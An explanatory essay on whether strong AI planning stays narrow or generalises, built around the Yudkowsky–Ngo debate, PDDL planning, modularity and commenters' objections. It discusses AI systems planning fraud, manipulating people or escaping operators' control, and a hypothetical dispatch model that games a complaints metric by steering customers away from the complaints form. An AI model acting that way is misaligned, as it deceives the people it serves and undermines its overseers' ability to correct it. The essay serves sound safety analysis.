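# Will Powerful Planning Stay Confined to Narrow Domains or Generalize?

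## What planning is and what it means for it to stay narrow

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their results and checking whether those results would achieve a goal. People plan journeys, chess programs plan moves, and haulage software plans van routes. Each of these belongs to a domain, a class of problems that share objects, actions and rules. AI systems now plan very well in some domains, such as theorem proving, but researchers disagree about what that implies for other domains. Some think hard problems share a common core of planning, so a system strong enough at one kind will be strong at most others. Others think a system's abilities depend on what it was trained to do and can stay limited to that. Two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, debated this at length in 2021, and the question remains unsettled.

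If planning can stay narrow, developers could build a system that designs drugs better than any chemist but is no better than a beginner at planning a fraud or an escape from its operators' control. A mistake in its goals would do limited damage, because the system could not plan well enough to stop people from correcting it. If planning cannot stay narrow, every very capable system will plan well in nearly every domain, whatever its developers built it for, so they cannot rely on its incompetence in other domains for safety.

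### The parts of a planning problem

The University of Edinburgh's *Automated Planning* course defines planning as explicit deliberation that chooses and organises actions by anticipating their outcomes. Torralba's lecture slides in *Automated Planning Tools for Intelligent Decision Making* include a shorter definition by the planning researcher Patrik Haslum, "the art and practice of thinking before acting." Anticipation is the essential part, so a driver who takes the same road home every evening out of habit reaches a goal without planning.

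A small delivery task has all the parts of a planning problem. A truck and a package are in Paris. The truck can drive between Paris and London. The goal is to have the package in London. This example is adapted from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025).

The state is the list of facts that hold at a given moment, here "truck in Paris" and "package in Paris". The actions are loading, driving and unloading. The model of consequences gives three things for each action: the facts it requires beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Driving from Paris to London requires "truck in Paris", adds "truck in London" and deletes "truck in Paris". Torralba uses the same scheme, with a precondition, an add list and a delete list. When the current state contains everything an action requires, the result follows mechanically:

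new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

The goal is a condition on states, and it doesn't specify where the truck ends up. Planning then means searching for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one that meets the goal. Planning.Wiki, an online reference for the field, represents this search as a tree with the initial state at its root and a branch for each action possible there. In Paris, the truck can either drive off empty, after which it can only come back, or load the package. Loading the package, driving to London and unloading it there meets the goal in three steps.

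This problem has six states, since the truck can be in two places and the package in three (either city, or aboard the truck). With one truck, *n* cities and *k* packages, there are *n*(*n* + 1)^*k* states, so ten cities and ten packages give about 260 billion. No program can examine every state in problems much larger than that, so planning well depends mostly on knowing which branches to skip.

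Planning researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. According to Planning.Wiki, it goes back to a competition for planning software that began in 1998. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) calls it the de facto standard for all but hierarchical problems, in which a planner breaks large tasks into smaller ones. As Corrêa and colleagues explain, a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions. For deliveries, it would state that trucks can be in cities and how driving changes a truck's location. The task file names the particular truck, package and cities, and gives the initial state and the goal. According to Linköping University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, any fact that the initial state omits counts as false,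 so nobody has to write that the package is not yet in London.

The planner, the program that does the searching, is separate from both files and need not contain anything about trucks. The same program can plan for satellites or card games, two examples from the TDDD48 online textbook's *What is planning*, if it is given a domain file for them. It also doesn't depend on the names used in the files. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their planning tasks with a random string, the change made no difference to conventional planners.

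A search procedure that works in any domain can be kept narrow by giving it only one domain file. But a system can also plan well in a domain with very little general search. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, a planner can simply put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. Corrêa and colleagues found that Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro often uses this recipe, which yields valid plans but is useless for delivering parcels. A high score in one domain may therefore result from general search, local recipes or a mixture of the two, and one cannot tell which from the score alone. Much of the disagreement about narrow planning stems from that uncertainty.

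### Ability, use and goals

"Narrow" can describe the scope of a system's ability, its use, or its goals. The scope of ability is the range of domains in which the system can plan well if someone sets it to do so. The scope of use is the range of domains in which it does plan when left to behave as it was trained. The scope of goals is the range of states of the world that its plans aim to bring about.

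Suppose a haulage firm puts a general-purpose language model in charge of its dispatch desk. The model's scope of ability is wide, because it could plan a wedding or an advertising campaign if asked, but its scope of use is narrow, because the firm only has it plan van routes. Its goals depend on how the firm trained it. If the training rewarded delivering parcels to the right addresses, its plans probably aim at that. If the training rewarded keeping complaints low, some of its plans may aim to change what customers do, for instance by steering them away from the complaints form. The model would still be running a dispatch desk with the same skills, but its aims would extend to more of the world, including how customers behave.

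Jerry Fodor's *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) gives a chess example that separates ability from goals in people. A player's moves depend on beliefs about the game and on whether the player is trying to win, trying to lose or just fooling around. Someone letting a child win needs the same understanding of chess as someone playing for a championship.

The hope that a powerful system would be unable to plan outside its own field is about what the system can do, so evidence about how it is used supports that hope only weakly. A manager who watched the model at the dispatch desk plan nothing but van routes for a year would still not know what it could do with a different request.

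Handling larger problems does not make a planner more general. In *Making sense of domain specificity*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) argue that the generality of a mental mechanism depends on how many distinct domains it is directed at. They point out that a mechanism that deals only with the natural numbers is confined to one domain, even though there are infinitely many numbers. By that measure, a program that routes a million parcels is no more general than one that routes ten.

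### What a module accepts and what it can consult

If planning did stay narrow inside a larger system, something about how the system is built would have to keep it narrow. One candidate from cognitive science is the module, a part of a mind that does one kind of job and is partly independent of the rest. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) gave the idea its modern form and listed features that modules tend to have. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science identifies domain specificity and informational encapsulation as the two most central features in Fodor's theory. They are easy to confuse because both restrict the flow of information.

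A module is domain-specific if it handles only one kind of input or problem. A module for recognising faces, for example, does nothing with a sentence. A domain-specific module can still accept varied inputs if it uses them to solve one kind of problem. Margolis and Laurence discuss a proposed mechanism for detecting cheats in social exchanges. The benefit might be money, a school place or the use of a car, but the mechanism always determines whether the person was entitled to it. A delivery planner could likewise take in maps, emails and phone messages and still solve only delivery problems.

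The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines an encapsulated module as one that can use only its inputs and its own store of information while it is working, not information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A person who has measured the lines and is certain they match can still see one as longer, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

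Either property can occur without the other. A conventional PDDL planner is domain-general, since it accepts problems from any domain, but it is also encapsulated, since it uses only the two files it is given. If a ferry strike has closed the route and the files omit the strike, the plan will send the truck to the port. A human dispatcher who handles only deliveries, but who heard about the strike on the radio and remembers which customer is on holiday, is specialised without being encapsulated. The two properties offer different protections to someone who wants to limit an AI system. Domain specificity would stop a delivery planner from planning a fraud, while encapsulation would stop it from using information the wider system has about its operators when it plans deliveries.

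Fodor listed "is it domain specific?" and "is it innate or learned?" as separate questions to ask of any cognitive system, although he thought that modules are typically innate. Theorists disagree about how much innateness matters. Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, found that some build it into the concept of a module while others treat it as irrelevant, and that they are similarly split over encapsulation and domain specificity. Margolis and Laurence see no reason why a mechanism acquired through years of chess should not count as domain-specific. They also caution that a skill can be confined to chess even though the mechanism behind it is general, a possibility that is relevant to AI as well.

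Reading is probably the best example of learned specialisation. Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved for it, yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds selectively to written words. Illiterate adults lack this response, according to earlier work reviewed in *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024). Brain damage can also take away the ability to read while sparing other abilities. *The impact of learning to read on visual processing* (Fernandes and Kolinsky, 2015) recounts the case of Monsieur C., whom the neurologist Déjerine described in 1892. After a brain lesion he could no longer read, but he could still write and had no other cognitive disorder.

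It is less clear how quickly such a region forms. Yeatman and colleagues randomly assigned children aged about five to a course in either letters or spoken language, with thirty hours of teaching over two weeks, and recorded their brain responses before and after. The two courses changed the responses of the future reading region differently. But most of the difference came from a weaker response to words in the spoken-language group, and the children who learned letters did not yet show a word-selective response.

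The learned kind of module is the relevant one for AI, since developers do not usually build a planning module into a language model by hand. The reading case makes it credible that practice alone can produce a specialised module. It supports the idea of a learned planning module less strongly, because reading is largely recognition. Fodor denied that central cognition, meaning the reasoning and planning that can draw on anything a person knows, is modular at all, but later theorists have disputed this.

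### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. At each point, the training procedure compares the network's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. The text covers many domains, including chess manuals, freight timetables, mathematical proofs and crime novels, and a network that predicts all this well has learned a great deal about which actions lead to which outcomes. A conventional planner would keep that information in a domain file, separate from the search, whereas a language model has whatever knowledge and search ability it possesses spread through the same set of numbers.

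Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples or tasks. A firm might fine-tune a model on several thousand well-made delivery schedules, and the model would then produce similar schedules more readily.

Reinforcement learning needs no examples to copy. The model generates several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. For the delivery problem, the checker could be a short program that runs each plan and awards a point if the package ends up in London. Mathematics and programming suit this method because their answers are easy to check. Models trained this way often write out long reasoning before they answer, trying one approach, dropping it and going back to another, much as a search program moves through its tree.

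These later stages now account for a growing share of progress, according to the International AI Safety Report, whose key findings the blog post *AI Safety* (2026) reproduces. Planning may be an example. Corrêa and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 of 360 planning problems and its successor GPT-5 solved 205. They think the improvement likely came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning, which is plausible, though successive commercial models differ in many ways.

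Language models learn from broad text before they undergo reinforcement learning, which complicates any test of whether planning stays narrow. Suppose a laboratory applies reinforcement learning to mathematics alone, and the model then plans deliveries better than before. The training may have built a general skill that carries over to deliveries, or it may equally have made the model better at using what it had already learned from freight timetables. This difficulty would not arise with a chess program that learned only from games against itself, but no language model has been trained that narrowly.

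## The case that strong planning is general by nature

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about this on Discord, with Nate Soares moderating. Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI. Ngo hoped that AI systems could do a lot of mathematics and science for people before they could take over the world. Yudkowsky doubted this because he thought any work valuable enough to matter would require a kind of planning that also works nearly everywhere else.

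He thought narrow systems were possible, and he corrected Ngo's summaries when they implied otherwise. In his view, someone who understood minds well enough could build almost any kind, even a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. His claim was about what training will produce by default, before anyone has that understanding. He also asked readers not to call anything in the conversation his main argument, since he had picked his points to answer Ngo's doubts.

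### Why hard problems might share a method

Yudkowsky described the activity that worries him as a search for an input *x* that makes *S*(*R*(*x*)) high, where *R* gives the result of *x* and *S* scores that result. In parcel delivery, *x* is a sequence of drives and loadings, *R*(*x*) is where everything ends up, and *S* checks whether the package is in London. In mathematics, *x* is a sequence of inferences, *R*(*x*) is the statement they establish, and *S* checks whether it is the desired theorem. In a fraud, *x* is a series of messages, *R*(*x*) is what the victim does, and *S* counts the money. *R* and *S* differ between fields, but the solver always has to find a good *x* among a vast number of bad ones.

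He calls this consequentialism, which here has nothing to do with the ethical theory of that name. It is planning in a broad sense, broad enough to include a cat's habits of catching mice, which past successes and failures have shaped. His case for its generality comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hard problems in different fields require the same operations. The solver has to set subgoals, predict what each step would lead to and search among the alternatives.
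2. Training tends to find what the problems share. A hard problem contains many subproblems, and one set of overlapping methods is easier to find than a separate solution for each.
3. So a system that becomes very good in one field has skill in other fields within easy reach, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

Ngo and Yudkowsky tested the first premise on mathematics. Ngo thought mathematics relies more on recognising patterns than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematicians pursue goals all the time, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones, and that they do it with brains that evolved to deal with stone tools and other people. He argued that if the same reasoning works for handaxes and theorems, an AI trained on theorems could plausibly come to make handaxes and manipulate people.

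He also thinks that effective plans in every field have what he calls coherence, meaning that their parts don't work against each other. Someone who pays five apples for an item, sells it for two oranges and trades the oranges for four apples has lost an apple for nothing. Training that penalises such losses will gradually remove them, whatever the goods are. But a planner can be coherent in one domain and useless in the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give the example of the chess program Stockfish in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate better than any person can, but it does nothing except play chess.

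Yudkowsky supported the second premise mainly with human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the genes it favoured were enough for humans to later develop nuclear power. He suggested that this may have happened because outwitting rivals required a model of other minds, which people could also apply to themselves. Reflecting on their own thinking would then have made their intelligence much more general, even though they still lived on the same savannah and were still selected for having offspring.

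Yudkowsky had made a related point years earlier to the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for many domains. Yudkowsky said that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and they design cars anyway. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, another page of the book's supplement, makes the same argument about skyscrapers and moon rockets, which our distant ancestors never encountered and so could not have evolved to build. On that page, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of generality.

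Humans are good evidence that general planning machinery can exist and that a blind selection process can find it. They are weaker evidence that such machinery is the easiest thing to find, since evolution also produced millions of species without it. Yudkowsky considered whether an AI might use only specialised learning to build nanotechnology (machines assembled atom by atom), the way a beaver builds dams. He noted that no animal has ever smelted iron for its claws, though it would be useful, which suggests that specialised learning has limits. But he granted that comparisons with animals are unreliable, because no animal plays chess either, and narrow AI systems play it superbly.

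The missing cortex also leaves open what is general in people, because it concerns what they are born with. A practised car designer may well have acquired specialised machinery, just as readers acquire a brain region for written words. In that case, the general part would be the ability to learn new domains. Yudkowsky said something close to this when Ngo asked what separates a chess player from a coloniser of galaxies. He replied that part of the answer is generality, which comes from learning new domains. A developer who relied on a system's narrowness would then have to worry about what it could learn as well as what it could already plan.

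### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky illustrated the conclusion with cars. Nobody could train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, even if it never saw a blue car in training. The patterns that training finds for red cars will be very close to those needed for blue cars.

Yudkowsky thought one could try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. The refusal would limit how the system is used but not what it can do, so, unlike a system that lacked the ability, it would stay limited only as long as the refusal held. In *AGI Ruin*, a later essay on MIRI's website, he compares a powerful system of this kind to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the properties that keep it from melting down.

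The essay also has a stronger version of the comparison, in which all algorithms for driving red cars generalise to blue ones. In 2021 he had said that an algorithm that drives only red cars was possible in principle, but that the first algorithm for driving red cars found in training would probably drive blue cars too. The two versions are compatible if "all" covers only the algorithms that training is likely to find. The essay's opening supports that reading, since he writes there that none of it is about what is impossible in principle.

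The example of red and blue cars is persuasive because paint has no effect on how a car handles, so the two domains differ only in something irrelevant to the task. Renaming everything in a planning problem is a similar change, and it makes no difference to conventional planners. Moving from Blocksworld to deliveries is a different kind of change, because the recipe for stacking blocks does not carry over. The car example cannot settle which kind of difference separates proving theorems from manipulating people, which is what Ngo and Yudkowsky disagree about.

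Yudkowsky answered that people underestimate the overlap because they don't know what proving theorems involves, and that if they knew, they would find it more plausible that the skill would spread. He admitted that he had never managed to explain the shared structure to people's satisfaction, and guessed that they would need something like homework exercises to see it. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, by making separate abilities look like one. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Not knowing how theorem proving works is therefore no reason to expect more overlap rather than less.

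### When a shared planner is the cheaper solution

Even if hard problems share a method, training will find it only if it is easier to reach than the alternatives. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what that depends on. Suppose training settles on whichever working solution takes the least training to reach. A planner fused to one domain, with its search and domain knowledge bound together, takes 60 units of training. A shared planner takes 100 units, plus 20 for the objects and rules of each domain.

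| Domains in training | Separate fused planners | One shared planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 140 |
| 3 | 180 | 160 |
| 10 | 600 | 300 |

In this example, training on one or two domains produces fused planners, and training on three or more produces a shared one. If a fused planner takes *f* units per domain, the shared core takes *c* and each domain adds *d*, the shared planner takes fewer units in total when the number of domains exceeds *c*/(*f* − *d*), provided that *f* is greater than *d*. Here that threshold is 100/40, or 2.5. It would rise to ten if the shared core took 400 units, or to twenty if the core still took 100 but a fused planner took only 25. The pressure towards generality therefore depends on how broad the training is and on the values of *f*, *c* and *d*, which nobody has measured for real networks. The second premise may well hold for a system trained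 on everything but fail for one trained only on chess.

Yudkowsky has a good reply, which is to count subproblems instead of fields. A system that only designs nanotechnology still has to choose materials, schedule experiments, diagnose faults and allocate equipment. If each of those counts as a domain in the table, training on a single job is broad enough to favour the shared planner. This is why his second premise mentions subproblems. It also means the argument is much stronger for large, varied jobs than for uniform ones.

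The order of training also affects whether domains share a planner. Suppose the system learns its domains one at a time and keeps whatever it has already built. It builds a separate fused planner for each of the first two domains, using 60 units each time. For the third, another fused planner would take 60 units, while a shared one would take 120. The system therefore adds another fused planner, and it does the same for every later domain, although a shared planner would have used fewer units in the long run. On these assumptions, training on many domains at once, as in the pretraining of language models, favours sharing more than training on them in sequence.

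A new domain is "within easy reach" in the sense that, once a shared planner exists, adding the domain takes 20 units instead of 60. The system still has to learn those 20 units' worth of objects and rules from somewhere, so it would not already be able to plan a fraud, for example, but it would learn to do so quickly. Blue cars are the special case in which the amount left to learn is close to zero.

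### Theorem provers and scientists

Yudkowsky conceded that a "shallow mind" might be able to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. If a machine-readable proof of one such theorem were enough to save the world, he said, a plausible approach would be to build a system that plays against itself and memorises a huge number of fairly simple patterns in proofs. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but its broad memory and deep search might be enough. He was not sure this would work, but nothing in his understanding of intelligence ruled it out.

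Yudkowsky added that such a prover would probably need an outer framework to direct its search, like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board game program. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests promising moves and a separate, fixed procedure looks ahead through them. A system built this way could be superhuman at formal proofs without being reflective or having aims in the wider world. Yudkowsky expected ability to spread more slowly from theorem proving than from other tasks. He also readily agreed that AI systems already beat people at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world.

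Ngo had in mind a system that understands mathematics more deeply than any person but understands little else. The system Yudkowsky allowed for would instead use memory and search to make up for shallow understanding.

Yudkowsky thought an AI that does science would be much more dangerous than one that proves theorems, for three reasons. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result, so a scientific AI has to produce things that convince people. It also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it has to model the real world. And it usually has to design experiments. That is a form of planning, because it has to search for a set-up whose outcome would distinguish between rival hypotheses.

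Suppose an AI is trying to determine which of two equally likely explanations of a disease is right. If both predict that a drug will work in 90% of patients, testing it on one patient won't help distinguish them. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the same test gives about half a bit of information on average, roughly half of what the AI needs to settle the question. To find an informative test, the AI has to predict what each possible intervention would do under each explanation, then choose among the interventions. Choosing laboratory experiments therefore requires a model of consequences and a search through actions, as other planning does.

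Yudkowsky and Soares extend the point in their book's supplement. A researcher halfway through building an apparatus may find that it needs stronger magnets and have to revise the plan. They conclude that because good predictions depend on well-planned investigation, a system that does no steering cannot make superhuman predictions.

Yudkowsky did allow for a middle case, an AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run. Such an AI would lack an important part of active science. He thought it might be more dangerous than an AI that did only pure mathematics and less dangerous than one that ran experiments, though training could still produce the experimenting kind by accident. When Ngo suggested that a system might reason only a little about its effects on the world, Yudkowsky answered that even a little of this reasoning requires most of the same machinery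 as a lot, just as a sixteenth-century workshop would need nearly the same equipment to make one mRNA vaccine as to make a million.

His concessions are consistent with his fears if we consider where the model of consequences comes from. In chess and formal proof, the rules supply *R* by specifying exactly what each move or inference does. A system can search extensively without learning how anything outside those rules behaves. In science, *R* is unknown, and a system that can work out how unfamiliar parts of the world respond to its actions can use that ability in many other places. This is a better reason to expect generality than the comparison with cars, because it identifies an ability that science requires and theorem proving doesn't.

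A second reason applies to large engineering projects. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that we can't train an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail a million times. The system would have to learn on problems it can practise repeatedly and then succeed on a very different one. Generalising far beyond its training is therefore a requirement of the task, not just a likely side effect of training. The argument doesn't apply where a system can practise the task itself many times, as in games, formal proof and much of programming.

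In a follow-up conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that training can give a system some abilities without much general intelligence. But Yudkowsky suspected that such shallow systems could not reach even an unintelligent person's capacity for science, which Ngo called a strong prediction. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* discusses a summary of the debate drafted by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky found it plausible but unlikely that narrow systems could do better research than people on making AI safe. Yudkowsky objected that this was not even plausible, because doing such powerful work would make the systems dangerous, however they did it.

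### General intelligence as a single capability

Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, while noting that the essay does not speak for Yudkowsky. Ruthenis holds that general intelligence is a single algorithm that a system either has or lacks. On this view, general intelligence has no domains to specialise in, and asking for a superhuman mathematician that can't scheme is incoherent.

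The argument starts from the premise that things follow different rules from their parts, as a ball does from its particles and a market does from its traders. No mind can hold the whole world in detail, so it has to work with summaries like "ball" and "market". Because it can't know in advance what the next useful summary will be like, it needs to be able to learn and use entirely new kinds of object. Ruthenis thinks this ability is the same whatever the objects are. Mathematics already requires it, because objects in different fields behave quite differently. A system that could invent a new field of mathematics would therefore also have the ability needed to invent deception, while a system without that ability would not be much use.

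Ruthenis supports the all-or-nothing claim with an analogy to Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that any computer can. A machine either has it or doesn't, and a machine that just misses it is far less capable. But Turing completeness concerns what a machine could compute with the right program and enough time and memory. A Turing-complete computer still needs a chess program to play chess. Likewise, having a general learning algorithm could be all-or-nothing while a system's planning skill still varied widely between domains, depending on what it had learned. Ruthenis accepts part of this, writing that engineering takes knowledge of the physical world on top of the general algorithm, and that a new general intelligence might be weak at first.

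The essay's first commenter raised a different problem with the analogy. The threshold for Turing completeness is so low that some very simple systems pass it. If intelligence works the same way, AI may have crossed the threshold decades ago, perhaps with the neural networks of the mid-1990s, and no sudden change lies ahead. The commenter also observed that logic, planning, strategic games and language had each once seemed to require a general core, but that engineers had built each one piecemeal.

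Yudkowsky's position leaves more room for degrees of generality. He sometimes speaks of possible AIs as more general than people, which makes little sense if generality is all or nothing, although Ruthenis attributes this difference mostly to wording. Shah expects an even more gradual change. He agrees that high-impact plans need the kind of reasoning Yudkowsky describes, but he thinks AI systems will develop it as their rules of thumb slowly become less shallow, and he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper break. If Shah is right, developers will have time to study partly general systems, and they could measure how far planning skill spreads between domains before it spreads to all of them.

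## The case that planning stays close to what it was trained on

Ngo's case begins with chess, which people once considered the pinnacle of human reasoning. The kind of program that mastered it turned out to be useless for almost everything else. In a written statement of his views, shared after the September debate, Ngo listed later examples. Go required a more flexible learning algorithm, but the systems that beat the best human players were nowhere near able to do anything else. He thought the same was true of the systems that mastered the video games StarCraft and Dota and those that predicted how proteins fold. Each time, a system met a famous challenge with far less generality than people had expected it to need. Ngo thought this would continue until after AI systems were superhuman at theorem proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

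Chess also illustrates the bias he had pointed out to Yudkowsky, that people tend to lump together abilities they don't understand. Before anyone had built a strong chess program, it was natural to suppose that playing well took the same intelligence as running a company.

But each of these systems learned one domain, from its own simulator or dataset. Training on one domain probably doesn't make a shared planner the more efficient solution, so Yudkowsky could accept all of Ngo's examples. The two disagreed about jobs as varied as scientific research, and Ngo needed a reason to think that training for those jobs would still leave large gaps.

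### Traits that training doesn't reward

Ngo reasoned that planning in the real world depends on several traits, each of which appears only if training rewards it. A chief executive, for example, needs long-term memory, motivation and the ability to stay on course for months. A system trained mainly to make predictions gains little from any of these, so Ngo thought it could come to understand the world much better than people do while being much worse than they are at pursuing goals in it.

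He gave the example of an AI trained to carry out scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It becomes very good at interpreting the data, but it loses track of its task when run for a week or a month. Remembering things over a long period is a separate skill, and training never required it. Developers could create this limit deliberately by training the system only in settings where a long attention span brings no benefit.

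Yudkowsky replied with the example of Transformer-XL, a language model. As he remembered it, the model was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo said a tenfold extension didn't surprise him. Yudkowsky said a hundredfold one wouldn't surprise him either, and Ngo admitted he would be only a little surprised and assumed it would happen eventually. That is a large concession, because going from day-long experiments to month-long projects is only a thirtyfold extension.

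A comment by Carl Shulman, another participant, suggests why such limits might disappear quickly. He pointed out that fewer errors per step could have an outsized effect on long chains of reasoning, in fields from programming to persuasion. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes completes a hundred-step plan 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. If practice at mathematics made a system more careful in general, it would also stay coherent over longer plans in other fields, even without training on long projects. Long-term coherence might then come with reliability, rather than being a separate skill that developers can leave out.

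Ngo's stronger example was self-modelling, a system's understanding that it is an AI and that people are training it. Evolution has built some kind of self-model into nearly every organism, and he thought an AI was very unlikely to acquire one by accident. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to do science might be so close to having a self-model that it could acquire one by chance, especially if a self-model were even slightly useful. Language models have an easier route than either of them discussed, because their training text includes many descriptions of AI systems and how companies train them.

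Ngo drew a practical conclusion by separating three kinds of training:

- prediction of text, code and video
- reinforcement learning on bounded tasks
- reinforcement learning on long-term goals in rich environments

He thought most of the danger came from the last of these, which he expected to arrive late because feedback on long-term goals is slow and realistic artificial environments are hard to build. By then, he thought, systems trained on bounded tasks would have changed the situation considerably. Yudkowsky agreed that keeping tasks bounded could matter, but he doubted that building environments would delay anyone for long, because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it.

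### The genome bottleneck

Humans are the main evidence that general planning machinery exists, so Ngo needed to explain why people are general without implying that AI systems must be. He pointed to what he called the genomic bottleneck. Parents can't pass on what they know through their genes, so each child has to rediscover or relearn everything its parents knew. A species in that position does best with a brain that can learn almost anything. Ngo argued that if genes had passed on more knowledge, individual humans would have been much less able to perform novel tasks.

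A neural network has no such limit. Everything it has learned is stored in its weights, which developers can copy exactly into the next version. Training can therefore keep adding specific knowledge without compressing it into a general method for learning.

Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on this point. Yudkowsky later called the bottleneck a valid reason why humans generalise. When he described a theorem prover whose skill would spread more slowly to other things, he mentioned that it lacked this bottleneck.

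John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with both of them in the comments on the published debate. He first objected that the size of the genome can't have been the constraint, because most of the human genome is junk and there was plenty of room for more inherited knowledge if that had been an advantage.

His second objection was that training pushes neural networks to compress what they learn even without a bottleneck. Suppose a network has *N* adjustable numbers, and one way of solving its training problems works as long as *M* of those numbers have the right values. The other *N* − *M* can take any values. The smaller *M* is, the more settings of the network implement that solution, and the more likely training is to find one of them.

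For example, in a network with 100 numbers that can each have ten values, a solution that fixes 30 of them exists in 10^70 versions, while one that fixes only 20 exists in 10^80, ten billion times as many. A random search would almost always find the more compact solution first. Wentworth expected real training to have the same tendency, even though it doesn't search at random.

Other commenters defended the bottleneck but attributed it to different causes. One noted that useful genes, unlike junk, need continual protection from mutation, so filling spare room in the genome with them adds a burden. Wentworth replied that this burden is fixed for each gene and doesn't limit how many there can be. Another argued that genes shape the mind only indirectly, so they can make an infant more interested in people but can't encode a good technique for chipping flint. A third observed that nothing an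 animal learns in its lifetime gets written into its genes. Ngo answered that he had meant a combination of these things and conceded that the burden of a large genome was probably not the main one.

The first objection therefore matters little, because it applies only to the size of the genome. The second is more serious, because it gives a separate reason to expect networks to learn general methods. But the most compact solution only has to work on the problems in training. For a network trained only on Blocksworld, it may well be to put every block on the table first, which is a short method but useless elsewhere. Wentworth's argument is a reason to expect a shared planner when training covers many domains, as it does for language models, but it barely applies to a system trained on one.

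### Chimpanzees and people

Yudkowsky also argued from how much more humans can do than other animals, which suggests that a mind can cross some threshold and become far more general. Ngo doubted that our ancestors' reasoning had changed this way, because human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains and the two lineages separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned much. He preferred to explain the gap by three smaller differences: humans have bigger brains, they have a range of small adaptations that help them learn from others, such as infants' tendency to mimic and pay attention to language, and they grow up in a rich culture.

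On this account, chimpanzees have fairly general intelligence, but nothing directs it towards the skills that people value. Evolution couldn't favour chimpanzees that were good at technology, because chimpanzees hadn't accumulated any. Ngo thought this was because culture builds up only when each generation copies the last accurately.

The amount of culture a group keeps is very sensitive to how reliably it passes techniques on. Suppose, for illustration, that a group invents five techniques per generation and passes on 90% of those it already has. Its stock levels off at 50, where it loses five techniques per generation and gains five. If it passes on 99%, the stock levels off at 500. Slightly better imitation produces ten times as much culture without anyone getting better at reasoning.

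Ngo inferred that AI will not repeat the jump, since language models learn from human culture from the start. He also considered an AI trained only to answer questions, which it does as well as a person. He claimed that getting this AI to match people at a range of real-world tasks, without training it on them, would be closer in difficulty to teaching chimpanzees science than to teaching adults a new abstract subject. Like the chimpanzees, the AI would have general intelligence but would never have applied it to the task.

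Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, found this unconvincing. She thought that predicting the world and influencing it probably have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky's position was so strong that her point wouldn't rescue it, and Barnes answered that she was only disagreeing with Ngo, not defending Yudkowsky. Her objection still stands, because a system that can predict what would happen if someone took a given action already has the model of consequences that a planner needs. Someone could build a planner by asking it about one action after another, whereas a chimpanzee has no comparable head start in science.

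Direct evidence about chimpanzees is limited. Ngo predicted that chimpanzees with human-like social adaptations and a human upbringing could do manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He cited Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, but called such results only moderately impressive and warned that they were probably heavily biased towards positive findings.

Even if Ngo is right about chimpanzees, his explanation supports gradual change more than narrow planning. If people owe their range of skills to good learning and a rich culture, we would expect a language model's planning to be broad from an early stage and to improve without a sudden jump, because the model learns well and is trained on most of what people have written.

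### Many abilities instead of one

Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many domains, which implies that progress on one ability does little for the others. Ngo and Yudkowsky both took GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as evidence against this. Yudkowsky said it was simpler in design and generalised more widely than even he had predicted when arguing with Hanson. Ngo agreed that it favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but he also counted it as some evidence against Yudkowsky, because GPT-3 could do many reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals.

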